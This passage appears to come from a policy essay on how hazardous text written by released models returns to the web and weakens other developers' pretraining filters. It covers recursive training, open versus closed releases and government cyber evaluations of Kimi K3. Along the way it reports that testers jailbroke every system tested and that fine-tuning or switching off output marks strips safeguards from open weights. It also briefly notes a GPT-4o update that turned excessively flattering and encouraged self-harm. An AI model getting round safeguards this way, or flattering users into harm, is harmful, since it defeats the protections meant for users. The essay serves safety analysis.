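The researchers also traced one page into a released training collection. They searched the parts of FineWeb built from two 2025 crawls, more than 443 million documents, for 36 machine-generated pages that Common Crawl had captured, and found one. That is consistent with the 3 per cent survival rate they measured by running archived pages from the same site through the FineWeb pipeline. A Markov chain generated the page, so the finding shows that machine-generated text can get from a website into a corpus, but not how often text from a language model does. Companies' own pipelines may also be stricter than the public ones.

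### Grok and ChatGPT's refusals

In December 2023 users noticed that Grok, xAI's chatbot, sometimes answered as if it were OpenAI's ChatGPT. Wccftech described a case in which Grok cited OpenAI's policy on malicious code instead of xAI's. In a 9 December post reproduced by The Daily Dot, xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin explained that "the web is full of ChatGPT outputs" and that xAI had accidentally collected some of them. He called the problem very rare, said it had been a huge surprise to the company, and promised that future versions of Grok would not have it.

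If Babuschkin was right, ChatGPT's output passed through every stage and changed how Grok behaved, without either company intending it. But this is xAI's own account, and a company would have reason to prefer an accidental explanation. Deliberate training on ChatGPT's answers would produce the same phrases, so outsiders could not tell from Grok's answers which had happened.

The text was a refusal, not hazardous material, and people noticed it because it named the wrong company. A laboratory protocol that entered the training data the same way would not name a company, so neither users nor the developer would have an easy clue to where the model had learned it.

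### When developers keep training on each other's outputs

The Grok case concerns one model at one time. In *What happens when generative AI models train recursively*, Vu, Reeves and Wenger (2025) analyze what happens when several developers repeatedly train on model outputs. They assume each developer trains on three kinds of data. The shared data are human-written texts that all developers use, such as an old Common Crawl release. The private data are human-written texts that only one developer has. The generated data are outputs of all the developers' latest models, mixed together on the web.

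After initial training on the shared and private data, the developers go through repeated rounds. Every model produces new text, which goes online. Each developer collects the whole pool, combines it with its original shared and private data, and updates its model. Two numbers between 0 and 1 set the mixture. The first, α, is the weight of the generated data, and the second, β, divides the remaining weight between private and shared data. For K developers, the weights are:

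- private data: (1 − α)β
- shared data: (1 − α)(1 − β)
- the outputs of each developer's model: α/K

With three developers and both numbers set to one half, a developer's mixture is one quarter private data, one quarter shared data and one sixth from each of the three models, including its own. (The paper's verbal definition links β to the shared data, but its formulas and its experiment link it to the private data.)

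Vu and colleagues prove their results for linear regression, where a model is a list of numbers fitted to data. At first, each developer's numbers depend only on the shared data and its own private data. After the first round, they also depend on the other developers' private data, even though no one has released it. If a developer's original data were too limited to determine some of its numbers, repeated rounds can fill the gap completely under certain conditions, including that developers keep reusing their original data. If α is 1 and they train only on outputs, random errors build up with every round.

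An invented example, calculated with the paper's update rule, shows how knowledge of a hazard moves between models. Knowledge is measured from 0 (none) to 1 (full). B's model starts at 1 because B's private data contain the hazard, and A's starts at 0 because A has removed every example. There are no shared data, α is one half, and both models generate the same amount of material on the subject. In the first round, A's only information about the hazard comes from the pool, which is half B's output at 1 and half A's own at 0, so A's model moves to 0.5. B's model falls to 0.75 because B now mixes its private data with A's uninformed outputs. A's model then averages 0.5 and 0.75 to reach 0.625 in the second round, and reaches 0.72 in the third. Over many rounds, both models approach 1.

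In the first round, A's result would be 0.5 for any α above zero. A has no original data on the subject to weigh against the pool, so even a small amount of generated material determines the result. For most subjects, human-made text would dilute what other models wrote. A successful hazard filter removes that text for one subject, so A's model can learn about it only from the generated material that enters its training data.

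Vu and colleagues also ran an experiment with real, though very small, language models. They took three copies of OPT-350m, which has 350 million parameters, and fine-tuned each on a different set of questions: secondary science, school mathematics or elementary science. The models then went through 15 rounds of training. Without generated data, each did worse on the others' subjects than the model that specialised in them. When half of the training mixture was generated, these differences largely disappeared. In one comparison, a model's error score on another's subject fell from about 3 to about 2, level with the specialist's. The models also became more alike, which the researchers regard as a possible drawback because shared biases could spread through all of them.

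They count the transfer as a benefit, since a model can pick up concepts that its own training data happened to lack. It does help a developer that left out medieval history by accident. But the mathematics is the same for accidental and deliberate gaps, so the process would also restore the weapons-relevant biology that Developer A left out on purpose.

Still, the model makes the transfer look easier than it would be for A. The model has no filter, whereas A would screen each new crawl and remove much of the hazardous material before training. In the linear example any amount of clean information is enough, but a language model may learn little from a handful of pages among billions. The researchers also made transfer easier in the experiment by prompting the models with questions from the private datasets. Much of the generated text therefore covered what the other models were missing,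 whereas only a small part of the generated text on the open web would concern the subject that A had removed.

Earlier research on model collapse, the decline of models trained repeatedly on generated text, suggests another obstacle. Vu and colleagues note that generated text tends to omit the rare content of the original data. Precise hazardous details are rare, so a model that writes whatever is most typical would seldom mention them. But a user who wants a particular detail can ask for it, then post the answer on a forum as easily as any other.

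## Which release choices put hazardous text on the web

Hazardous text can return to developer A's crawl only if some model was able to write it and nobody stopped that model. Both conditions depend largely on whether developer B filters its pretraining data and whether it publishes the weights. Nobody appears to have measured how much hazardous text each combination of these choices puts on the web, so this section compares what each combination allows.

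| Release | What the model knows | Who can stop it writing | Can B reverse the decision? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered and closed, with output safeguards | The hazardous material | B | Yes, though posted text stays online |
| Unfiltered and open-weight | The hazardous material | Only the person running the copy | No |
| Filtered and open-weight | Little of it, unless someone adds it | Only the person running the copy | No |
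| Filtered and closed | Little of it, unless a prompt or search tool supplies it | B | Yes, though posted text stays online |

Only safeguards stop an unfiltered closed model from giving users hazardous text, and these are imperfect. The UK Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* summarises two years of government testing, in which testers found a way around every system's safeguards. But the time they needed to find a universal jailbreak, a general method of defeating a model's safety rules, rose from minutes to several hours between model generations.

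Developers also differ in how much effort they put into safeguards. In autumn 2025 CAISI, the U.S. government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, used a common jailbreak to send overtly malicious requests to several models. DeepSeek's most secure model responded to 94 per cent of them, compared with 8 per cent for the U.S. reference models. The U.S. models in the evaluation included gpt-oss, whose weights are public, so the difference may be due more to how the companies trained their models than to whether the weights were public.

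A filtered open-weight model gives an ordinary user little hazardous text. But someone with the right documents can fine-tune the knowledge back in and upload the result, so only one person has to do this work. The filtered closed model is the safest of the four for A. Its remaining weakness is hazardous text that a user or a search tool adds to its context.

An invented example shows how the four release choices might compare in volume. Suppose that in one month a closed model receives 100,000 requests for hazardous explanations and blocks 98 per cent of them, while an open-weight model with fewer users receives 5,000 and blocks none. Suppose also that filtering removes the hazardous content from four answers in five, and that users post one answer in a hundred. The closed model then adds 20 hazardous pages to the web without filtering and 4 with it, while the open-weight model adds 50 without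 filtering and 10 with it.

The unfiltered closed model could easily add more hazardous pages than the unfiltered open-weight one. If it blocked only 90 per cent of requests, it would add 100 pages a month, twice as many as the open-weight model. Its developer could then cut this to one page a month by raising the blocking rate to 99.9 per cent, an option the open-weight model's developer does not have.

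### Why open weights matter most

Removing the safeguards from downloaded weights takes little work. Casper and colleagues report that a few dozen steps of fine-tuning have consistently been enough to undo refusal training and similar methods, and that the most resistant methods last several hundred steps when outside testers attack them. Even a model that withstood thousands of steps might delay an attacker by only minutes and cost them only tens of dollars in computation.

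The developer also can't see what people do with the copies, which is one reason it is hard to estimate how much hazardous text these models produce.

Marking works badly for the same models. Some marks depend on how the program picks each word, and a user who runs the program can switch them off. Other marks are built into the weights, but Casper and colleagues cite evidence that these can become undetectable after ordinary modifications such as fine-tuning or compressing the model. So if A uses marks to recognise returning text, it will tend to miss text from models that have no working output controls.

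Most importantly, a developer cannot undo an open release. In April 2025, outside testers found that an update to GPT-4o had made it excessively flattering and inclined to encourage self-harm, so OpenAI went back to an earlier version. It could not have done the same with its open model gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than three million times a month by late 2025. A hosting site can make a model harder to find by removing its page, but existing copies keep working.

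No later decision by a developer can stop people from generating hazardous text with models that have already been released. Even if every developer began filtering tomorrow, anyone could still run last year's unfiltered models and post the answers. People may post fewer such pages, though, as they move to newer models.

Much of this floor is of unknown quality. Casper and colleagues read the documentation of ten widely downloaded open-weight language model families released in 2025. The documentation for four, including DeepSeek-R1 and GLM-4.5, did not mention selecting training data for safety. Alibaba's Qwen3 and Google's Gemma 3 had one to three sentences on it, and only IBM's Granite 3.3 had a dedicated section. Some of the descriptions covered later training, not pretraining. Developers may filter without saying so, but A cannot count on that.

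Until B uploads the weights, it can still decide not to publish them. Casper and colleagues recommend that a developer first offer the model through its own service, watch for misuse, and then decide whether to publish the weights. None of the ten families' documents described a developer doing this.

### Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro

Moonshot AI, a company in Beijing, introduced its Kimi K3 model on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. Government testers examined the model's hacking abilities between those dates. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that K3's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting offensive operations or attempting to write exploits, which are programs that turn a software flaw into an attack.

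Kimi K3 was not especially good at hacking. ExploitBench measures how far a model gets towards a working attack on each of 41 flaws in the software that runs web code in Chrome. K3 scored 32 per cent, and GLM-5.2, previously the most capable open-weight model at hacking, scored 24 per cent. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives 76 per cent for the leading U.S. models. Those models gained full control of the target in an average of 20 of the 41 cases, while K3 did so in none.

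In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best U.S. models, and completed the attack in one of ten attempts. The network had no active defenders, so this success shows a danger to small, poorly protected organisations more than to well-run ones.

UK AISI and CAISI had switched off the closed models' system-level safeguards to measure their maximum capabilities. The public gets versions with the safeguards on. A weaker model that answers every request may therefore add more hazardous text to the web than a stronger one that refuses most of them, even though the weaker model scores lower.

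The Decoder suggests that Anthropic's safeguards may explain K3's weakness at hacking. Michael Kratsios, the U.S. science adviser, had accused Moonshot of training K3 on answers from Anthropic's model Fable. Anthropic blocks advanced hacking requests, so those answers would contain little advanced hacking material. If this is right, it counts in favour of output safeguards, because one company's safeguards kept hazardous material out of another's training data. But the explanation rests on an accusation, and it concerns deliberate training on another model's answers, not model output picked up by a web crawl.

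Moonshot still published Kimi K3's weights after the test, along with a technical report, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure*. After that, the quality of K3's safeguards made little difference, because any user could remove them.

Moonshot took a different approach to the next version, Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it announced in October 2026. According to The Indian Express, the company said it had removed cyber-related data from the training corpus and from the reinforcement-learning environments (simulated tasks in which a model practises and earns rewards), while keeping general coding skills. It said it did not want to release open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

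On Moonshot's internal test of finding and exploiting software flaws, K3.1 Pro scored 81.0 per cent, and a similar version without these measures scored 90.5 per cent. Nobody outside the company has verified the figures. If they are accurate, the measures doubled the share of problems the model failed, from 9.5 to 19 per cent, but it still solved about four in five.

The test may also be very small. IT之家's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, a Chinese technology site's report on the release, gives scores on the same test of 85.7 for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and 57.1 for GLM-5.3. K3.1 Pro's two scores and these two all correspond to whole numbers out of 21, namely 17, 19, 18 and 12. If the test has 21 problems and each model tried them once, K3.1 Pro solved two fewer problems with the data removed, which could easily be chance. A larger set or repeated attempts would measure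 the difference more reliably.

Another reason to expect a modest effect is that Moonshot may not have filtered K3.1 Pro's pretraining data. The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that the text was removed from the mid-training data, not the pretraining data. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, a commentary on Moonshot's announcement, concludes that the new model has the same base as K3 and differs mainly in its post-training. If so, K3.1 Pro kept whatever K3 had learned about hacking in pretraining, and the case is weak evidence about the kind of hazard filtering A uses.

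Moonshot AI released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on schedule. Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro* reports that they became available on Wednesday 4 November under a licence that lets people modify and redistribute the model. Agent Arena, an outside ranking, has since placed K3.1 Pro first among open-weight models based on more than 17,500 real sessions. That ranking measures general usefulness, and no independent test of the model's hacking skills appears to have come out by early December 2026.

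Moonshot keeps some influence over how people use K3.1 Pro. The full weights take up about 5.6 terabytes, and about 1.4 even when heavily compressed, which is too much for a home computer. Most people will therefore use the model through a hosting company, which could block hazardous answers. The licence requires businesses that sell access and earn more than $20 million a year to sign an agreement with Moonshot, and Moonshot could in principle use it to require safeguards. The requirement does not cover smaller hosts or people who run the model on their own hardware.

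Removing the data could not lower the level of hazardous capability available to the public, because K3 was already public and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored higher than K3.1 Pro on Moonshot's own test. At best, it kept that level from rising, since the version without the measures would have outscored DeepSeek's model. That is a real benefit if the scores hold up, but it lasts only until another developer releases a stronger model.

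### How far open-weight models lag behind

A closed developer's safeguards can hold back a particular kind of text for roughly as long as open-weight models lag behind closed ones. After that, people can get the text from a model without working safeguards. Casper and colleagues put the lag at 6 to 12 months, using estimates from 2024 and 2025. The Decoder reports a more recent UK AISI estimate of 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 at the start of 2025.

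Tests of hacking skill show that the lag varies a good deal with the task. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) describes the gap in this field as "real but narrowing". K3.1 Pro scored 74.7 per cent on ExploitBench in Moonshot's own tests, close to the 76 per cent that the government testers found for leading U.S. models three months earlier. K3 scored 32 per cent in the government test, so K3.1 Pro seems to have more than doubled its predecessor's score despite being trained on less hacking data. The comparison is loose because Moonshot may have tested under different conditions. Moonshot also reports 91 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5 and 100 per cent for GPT-6 Astra.

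Two commercial tests found smaller gaps. The Geek's *DeepSeek сравнялась с закрытой моделью OpenAI в части задач по взлому сетей* reports that a DeepSeek model completed 73 per cent of tasks on average in simulated company networks built by the testing firm Vals. Daybreak, a hacking model that OpenAI offers only to trusted partners, completed 81 per cent. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* reports that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93 per cent of planted flaws in every run of a test by the security firm A Security, beating all five closed models. Those five came from Google, xAI and OpenAI, so the test did not cover Anthropic's models.

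Meanwhile, the best closed models have moved further ahead on harder problems. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a UK AISI test on a simulated network with strong protections and no planted attack route. With their safeguards off, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. If the usual lag between closed and open-weight models applies, an open-weight model could do the same in 2027, but a lag estimated from easier tasks may not hold for this one.

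All these tests measure whether a model can carry out an attack, but a web crawl collects text. *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* (2026), from the security testing company Irregular, attributes the remaining gap less to gaps in basic knowledge than to difficulty sustaining a long operation and recovering from setbacks. A model with those difficulties can still explain a technique clearly, so the lag in writing hazardous explanations is probably shorter than the lag in hacking.

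It may be shorter still in biology. Moonshot reported that K3.1 Pro scored 80.6 on BioMysteryBench, between GPT-6 Astra at 78.9 and Claude Opus 5.5 at 81.9. These scores are weak evidence about weapons-relevant knowledge, which developers have more reason to filter. No test in the table measures that knowledge directly.

### The case for open release

Open-weight models also have large benefits, including for safety. Casper and colleagues point out that the release of DeepSeek-R1 let independent researchers study a model close to the frontier, and that withholding weights could hold back science or concentrate power in a few companies. Research on whether filtering survives fine-tuning depends on models that outsiders can modify.

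Defenders also use open-weight models. Hugging Face relied partly on them when it responded to an attack by OpenAI's models in July 2026. Moonshot argues that such models let more organisations check their own software, including old systems that get little attention. Their lower cost strengthens this argument. In the Vals tests, an attack with DeepSeek cost $2 to $3 in computation, compared with $17 to $46 with an OpenAI model. Rayan Krishnan, who runs Vals, thinks the low price gives defenders a strong incentive to choose open models.

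In biology, a developer could keep most of these benefits by filtering before it publishes, since few users need weapons-relevant detail. Harmful hacking knowledge is harder to separate from useful knowledge, because a defender looking for a flaw needs much the same skill as an attacker. Casper and colleagues list this as an open question for data filtering.

A second objection is that closed models may be the larger source of hazardous text today. If xAI's account is right, the returning text in the Grok episode came from ChatGPT, a closed model. The studies that estimate how much web text is model-written do not identify which models wrote it. If closed models have many more users, they could add more hazardous text than open-weight models even with a low rate of failed safeguards, as in the invented example with 90 per cent blocking. A would be wrong to assume that hazardous text would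 stop returning if there were no open-weight models.

Finally, only a minority of users ever ask for hazardous text, and even fewer post it. Someone planning an attack has good reason to keep the instructions private. The people who post are more likely to be students, hobbyists and security researchers, who routinely publish the flaws they find. Having so few people post lowers the expected amount of hazardous text from all four kinds of release, but does less to limit the worst case. One person with an open-weight model could generate thousands of hazardous pages automatically, and the model's developer could not stop them by suspending an account.

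## How returning text changes estimates of what filtering can achieve

Nobody appears to have counted the hazardous pages that other developers' models add to developer A's crawls, so any calculation of their effect on A's filter has to use invented numbers. Such a calculation still shows which quantities matter and who controls them.

### An illustrative model of leakage

Let H be the number of human-written hazardous documents in a crawl and M the number of model-written ones. A's filter catches a share r_h of the first group and a share r_m of the second. Whatever it misses stays in the training data:

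Leakage = (1 − r_h)H + (1 − r_m)M

M is the sum over all developers, m_A + m_B + m_C and so on, where m_B is the number of hazardous pages in the crawl that people produced with B's models. A's release choices affect only m_A. A also decides which crawls to use and can improve r_h and r_m as far as its classifiers allow.

Suppose there are 100,000 human-written hazardous documents (H) and the filter catches 95 per cent of them (r_h). Without model-written text, 5,000 hazardous documents leak through the filter. If other developers' models add another 20,000 and the filter catches only 80 per cent of those, 4,000 more leak through, for a total of 9,000. The table compares this total with the results of three ways to reduce it.

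| Case | Human-written leakage | Model-written leakage | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No model-written text | 5,000 | 0 | 5,000 |
| 20,000 model-written documents, 80% recall | 5,000 | 4,000 | 9,000 |
| Other developers halve their hazardous output | 5,000 | 2,000 | 7,000 |
| A raises recall on model-written text to 95% | 5,000 | 1,000 | 6,000 |
| A excludes new text | 5,000 | 0 | 5,000 |

Leakage rises by 80 per cent between the first two rows, although A has changed nothing. Overall recall falls only a little, to 92.5 per cent (111,000 of 120,000 hazardous documents), and a developer that watched only this figure might think its filter had become slightly worse. Model-written documents make up a sixth of the hazardous text but almost half of what gets through.

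In the third row, A's leakage falls by 2,000 documents because of a decision other companies made. If those companies doubled their hazardous output, A's leakage would rise to 13,000.

Raising r_m is the most A can do alone while still using new text. Model-written leakage is the product of M and the miss rate, so cutting the miss rate from 20 to 5 per cent reduces it as much as a three-quarters cut in everyone else's hazardous output. It also makes A less sensitive to what others release, because a further 1,000 model-written documents would add 50 to leakage instead of 200. But if M doubles twice, from 20,000 to 80,000, the improved filter will miss 4,000 model-written documents, as many as the old one missed before M grew.

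A could instead make up the difference on human-written text, but it would have to raise r_h from 95 to 99 per cent to get back to 5,000. The last few points of recall require discarding more harmless documents than earlier points do.

The last row is the only one in which A does not depend on other developers. It assumes that all 100,000 human-written documents are older than the cutoff. With the cutoff, A also loses everything people have written since.

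The value of 95 per cent for r_h is plausible. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) reports that the *Deep Ignorance* classifier has a recall of 98 per cent at a precision of 44 per cent, so more than half of the documents it flagged were harmless. A full pipeline would catch somewhat less because the keyword screen also misses some documents. The values for M and r_m have no similar evidence behind them.

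### Why document counts can mislead

The formula counts every leaked document equally, but 4,000 documents can teach a model a lot or almost nothing. If they all repeat what is in the 5,000 human-written documents that leaked anyway, A's model is only trained on the same facts more often. The 4,000 documents matter more if they get past the filter where the originals did not, if they contain knowledge that people never put on the web, or if they stay online after the originals are gone.

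If each hazardous fact appears in one human-written document and models restate all of these facts equally often, about 3,800 of the 4,000 leaked model-written documents would restate a fact that A's filter had caught, because the filter removed 95 per cent of the originals. Each of these 3,800 documents would restore a fact to the training data.

Returning text matters less for facts that appear in many places. At 95 per cent recall, a fact with 20 independent human-written sources has a 64 per cent chance that at least one of them gets past the filter, so a model-written copy often adds nothing new. For a fact with three sources, the chance is only 14 per cent. A filter therefore removes rare facts most completely, and returning text could do the most to restore them.

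The evidence is mixed on whether r_m is lower than r_h. Chen and colleagues developed their classifiers on machine-written documents. A filter built this way might catch chatbot answers more often than human-written pages, in which case less returning text would get past the filter than the example assumes. Rathi and Radford trained a document classifier on data that was about three-quarters academic papers. Its F1 score was 0.92 on held-out text of the same kind and 0.94 on educational web pages, so a change in the form of the text does not always hurt a classifier, though those web pages were well-written prose.

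A keyword screen like the one O'Brien and colleagues used is the more likely weak point. A short forum answer that explains a technique in everyday words may contain fewer than two of the listed terms, in which case it would never reach a classifier.

Developer A could retrain its classifier on model-written pages, but someone has to label them correctly. If A filters whole documents, it would need new labels from experts or a much better model, rather than from its old filter. Rathi and Radford tested something similar to reusing the old filter by training a strong classifier on labels from a weak one. The strong classifier did better than the weak one at judging individual tokens but worse at judging whole documents.

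On the second condition, research on ordinary facts suggests that large text collections mostly repeat one another. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues compared how well five collections covered the same trivia questions in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022). A fact that was common in one collection was usually common in the others, with rank correlations between 0.87 and 0.97. If model-written pages follow the same pattern, most of them will repeat existing facts rather than add new ones.

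Hazardous text may be an exception in two ways. B's model may have learned from licensed books or papers that A's crawler cannot reach, and a user who posts the model's answer puts that knowledge on an open page. A capable model can also combine facts from separate papers or explain why an experiment failed, and the result may not appear in any human writing. The filtering experiments measured neither effect. O'Brien's team added text from a newer model to its training data, but that text was deliberately falsified versions of existing papers, so it could not show whether a model contributes correct knowledge that the originals lack.

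The third condition concerns pages that are later removed, as when a journal withdraws a paper or a university takes down a protocol after someone points out the danger. Later crawls will not contain the page, but a model trained on an earlier crawl can still write out its contents, and if B has published the weights, no one can prevent this. Removing the original then lowers H in A's next crawl while M stays the same or grows. How often this happens is unclear. It would matter least to a developer that still trains on old crawls, since these contain the original.

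### How often a model has to see a fact

A leaked document does harm only if the model learns from it. The trivia study by Kandpal and colleagues gives a first idea of how many documents this takes. For each question, the researchers counted the pretraining documents that mentioned both its subject and its answer, such as Dante and Florence. BLOOM, a 176-billion-parameter model from 2022, answered 25 per cent of questions with about 10 such documents and more than 55 per cent of those with about 10,000. Only a third of the documents in a sample the team read contained enough to answer the question, so 10 matching documents would include three or four that state the fact.

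Rare facts might simply be harder, so the researchers also trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model twice, the second time without the documents relevant to a sample of questions. Accuracy fell sharply on questions with many relevant documents in the original training data. It hardly changed on questions with few, because the first model could not answer those either.

These figures can be used to estimate roughly how leakage affects what a model knows. BLOOM's accuracy rose by about 30 points over a thousandfold increase in documents, or 10 points for each tenfold step if the rise was even. At that rate, a filter that cuts hazardous documents from 100,000 to 5,000 lowers accuracy by 13 points. If returning text then raises the count to 9,000, accuracy recovers by 2 to 3 points. Leakage has almost doubled, but about four-fifths of the filter's effect remains. This estimate assumes that every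 fact loses and regains documents in the same proportion, and its slope comes from trivia questions and an old model.

The relation may also be much less smooth. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) mixed invented biographies into ordinary web text and tested what models remembered of them. A model with 410 million parameters remembered almost nothing when biographies made up 30 per cent of the training text, but answered about four-fifths of the questions correctly when they made up 40 per cent. Longer training did not make up for a low share. With biographies at 20 per cent, the model still remembered almost nothing after seeing each one about 200 times, and a smaller model with 70 million parameters also failed after seeing each one about 3,000 times.

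Gu and colleagues attribute the threshold to the model's limited capacity. Training uses that capacity for whatever most reduces total prediction error, so the model does not store a rare fact until it makes up a large enough share of the text. The threshold is therefore a frequency, not a fixed number of exposures. If this holds for hazardous facts, the model will learn nothing from some leaked documents, but a modest amount of returning text could have a large effect by lifting a fact over the threshold.

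How the returning text is distributed would then also matter. If 4,000 leaked pages cover 4,000 different details, each detail gains one exposure. If the pages instead repeat answers to the same 40 questions that users keep asking chatbots, each answer gains 100. In one of Gu's tests, the researchers removed half of a set of Wikipedia biographies but kept biographies at the same share of the training text, so each remaining one appeared twice as often. The model learned four times as many facts in total.

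Short restatements helped even more. When the researchers added very compact versions of the same biographies, equal to 30 per cent of the original text, the model learned 20 times as many facts. These versions listed only a name, a birth date and an occupation, a format no chatbot would use unless asked. But a chatbot's summary of a long paper also states the main facts in less text, so it could teach a model more per word than the paper does.

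Other experiments show no threshold. Shilov and colleagues trained a 64-million-parameter model on simple stories in English and Spanish and tried to keep it from learning Spanish by filtering. They varied the share of Spanish stories that the filter missed, and the model learned much of the Spanish even when that share was small. The Spanish stories were translations by another language model, Claude 3 Haiku, so the text that the filter missed was itself model-written. Rathi and Radford recall a similar case with GPT-2, an early OpenAI model that learned basic French from short phrases scattered through English pages.

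The two sets of results probably differ because of what the models had to learn. One person's birth date does not help predict anyone else's, while every Spanish story uses the same grammar and many of the same words. Weapons-relevant biology contains both kinds of knowledge. A specific mutation or quantity is like a birth date, and a model may need to see it many times to learn it. General laboratory reasoning is more like a language, and a model could learn it from many leaked documents even if no single detail appeared twice.

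### Whether larger models need more thorough filtering

Frontier models are hundreds of times larger than most of the models in these experiments. Casper and colleagues left open whether models that large need more thorough filtering.

Gu's results suggest that larger models can learn rarer facts. In the biography experiments, the threshold frequency fell roughly in inverse proportion to model size raised to the power of 1.15, so a model ten times larger could learn a fact about 14 times rarer. Gu also found the same kind of pattern in the Llama 2, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 families, using Wikipedia page views as a proxy for how often a fact appears on the web.

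In the leakage example, suppose that a small, unfiltered model can only just learn a certain hazardous fact, and that the fact's frequency is proportional to the number of hazardous documents. To keep a model ten times larger from learning it, A would have to make the fact at least 14 times rarer. A filter that leaves 5,000 of 100,000 documents makes it 20 times rarer, which is enough. If 9,000 documents are left, the fact is only 11 times rarer, and the larger model learns it. For a model a hundred times larger, the fact would have to be about 200 times rarer, which requires 99.5 per cent recall even without any returning text. These figures are not forecasts, since the exponent comes from small models and invented biographies.

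Shilov and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from different evidence. They cite research on data poisoning, in which someone plants documents to change how a model behaves. The number of documents needed stayed roughly constant as models grew, so they infer that larger models require more accurate classifiers. But planted documents usually teach one simple reaction, so these results are weak evidence about how models learn technical knowledge.

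Rathi and Radford's finding that filtering has a greater effect on larger models does not contradict this, because they compared each filtered model with an unfiltered one of the same size. As models grow, that gap can widen even while the filtered model learns more from whatever leaks. The danger that A's model poses depends more on what the model knows than on the gap.

*DETER* (2026) combines filtering with a second measure that trains the model against learning medical text. It notes that documents the filter misses remain available to ordinary pretraining. Its experiments used models of up to 1.03 billion parameters and did not systematically vary the classifier's quality, so they do not show how quickly protection declines as recall falls.

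A developer might instead reduce how much the model learns from each missed document. Shilov and colleagues reserve a small part of the network for the hazardous subject. Documents that the classifier labels hazardous can change only that part, and the developer sets it to zero after training. Hazardous documents without a label also mostly affect that part. In one run, the model was trained on 144 million tokens of unlabelled Spanish and learned about as much as an ordinary model would from 965,000, which is less than 1 per cent of that amount.

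In the formula, this leaves the number of leaked documents unchanged but greatly reduces the effect of each. The method would suit a developer that expects r_m to fall in ways it can't predict. Its drawbacks include needing about 5 per cent more computation to reach the same general ability in a test on Wikipedia, and Shilov's team tried it only on models of up to 254 million parameters.

### A filtered model that can search the web

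One could object that if A's model has a search tool, it makes little difference whether the hazardous forum page was in the training data, because the model can open the page and read it.

The evidence for this objection is strong for simple facts. Kandpal and colleagues gave models the Wikipedia paragraph that contained the answer, and accuracy rose most on the rarest facts, which the models had been worst at recalling. An ordinary search program that supplied three paragraphs, not always the right ones, also helped most with rare facts. Filtering makes hazardous facts rare, so they are the kind of fact that search helps with most. In the open-book test by O'Brien and colleagues, filtered models did well when given the relevant abstract.

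A search tool also lets a model reach hazardous documents regardless of the filter's recall. In the worked example, A's model trains on 9,000 hazardous documents, but a search tool could find any of the 120,000 that are still online. Returning text increases leakage by 80 per cent but increases the number of pages a search could reach by only 20 per cent. For a model with unrestricted search, human-written pages are therefore the larger problem, unless the originals have disappeared or model-written pages are easier to find and follow.

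What the model learned in training still matters, because planning an experiment takes more than finding an answer in a given text. The planner also needs to know which question to ask, notice when a source is wrong and connect facts from several pages. Rathi and Radford's filtered models, which lacked medical background, often misused medical words when answering medical questions, and one said that bone cysts were a type of bacteria. These models were small and had no documents to consult. A large filtered model with a good search tool would do much better, but it is unclear how much the missing background would still limit it.

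At least for a closed model, search is also easier to control than knowledge in the weights. A can block particular pages, log queries and run the hazard filter on search results before the model reads them. Rathi and Radford add that a filtered model would have to reason at length about an unfamiliar subject, which gives a monitoring program more text in which to spot a dangerous request. These controls don't work for an open-weight model running on a user's own machine.

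The objection is therefore strongest against filtered open-weight models, where the difference between 5,000 and 9,000 leaked documents may hardly matter on factual questions. It is weaker against closed models with controlled search and against any model that runs offline. Anyone estimating what filtering achieves should state which of these cases they are describing.

### How to report a filtering result

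Developers publish little of the data needed to fill in the formula. A single recall figure would not be enough, because it applies only to one mixture of text from one time. A useful report would give the date of the newest crawl in each training phase and separate recall figures for human-written and model-written text.

The separate figures matter because a developer can count what its filter removed but not what it missed. In the example, A removes 111,000 hazardous documents. If it assumes 95 per cent recall throughout, it will conclude that about 5,800 got through. If it knows that 16,000 of the removed documents were model-written and that recall on such text is 80 per cent, it can divide 16,000 by 0.8 to estimate M at 20,000, and so arrive at the correct leakage of 9,000. In reality, A would first have to exclude false positives and sort the rest by origin with an imperfect detector,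 so its estimate would be rougher.

To measure recall, a developer needs hazardous documents identified without the filter's help. A common shortcut is to check only the documents that the filter flagged. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026), a project that adds comments to harmful pages in the training data, audited its classifier this way. Of 975 documents that the classifier had rated severe, a second check by people or models confirmed 2.7 per cent as severe and found 61 per cent benign, including spam, source code and safety data sheets. The project acknowledges that such an audit measures how many flags are wrong but not how many harmful documents the classifier missed.

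A could estimate recall by building a test set, which is more practical than reading a random sample of the accepted pages. If 9,000 hazardous documents remain in a crawl of 2.14 billion pages, that is one in about 240,000, so someone who read 10,000 pages would probably find none. To build the test set, A could ask several developers' models for explanations of proxy knowledge, format the answers as forum posts, blog articles and question-and-answer pages, and run them through the whole pipeline, including the keyword screen. With 400 such documents and a true recall of 80 per cent, the measured recall would usually be within 4 points of the true figure, which is precise enough to distinguish 80 per cent from 95.

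The labels in the test set should not come from the classifier under test. *No Safe Dose* (2026), a study of image-generating models, warns that "0%" unsafe images in a training set means only that the labelling program found none. Models trained on such a set still produced unsafe images, in one case 16.6 per cent of the time. Further training on only safe images raised this to 25.3 per cent. Images differ from technical text in many ways, but this increase is a reason to test a filtered model after post-training as well as at the end of pretraining.

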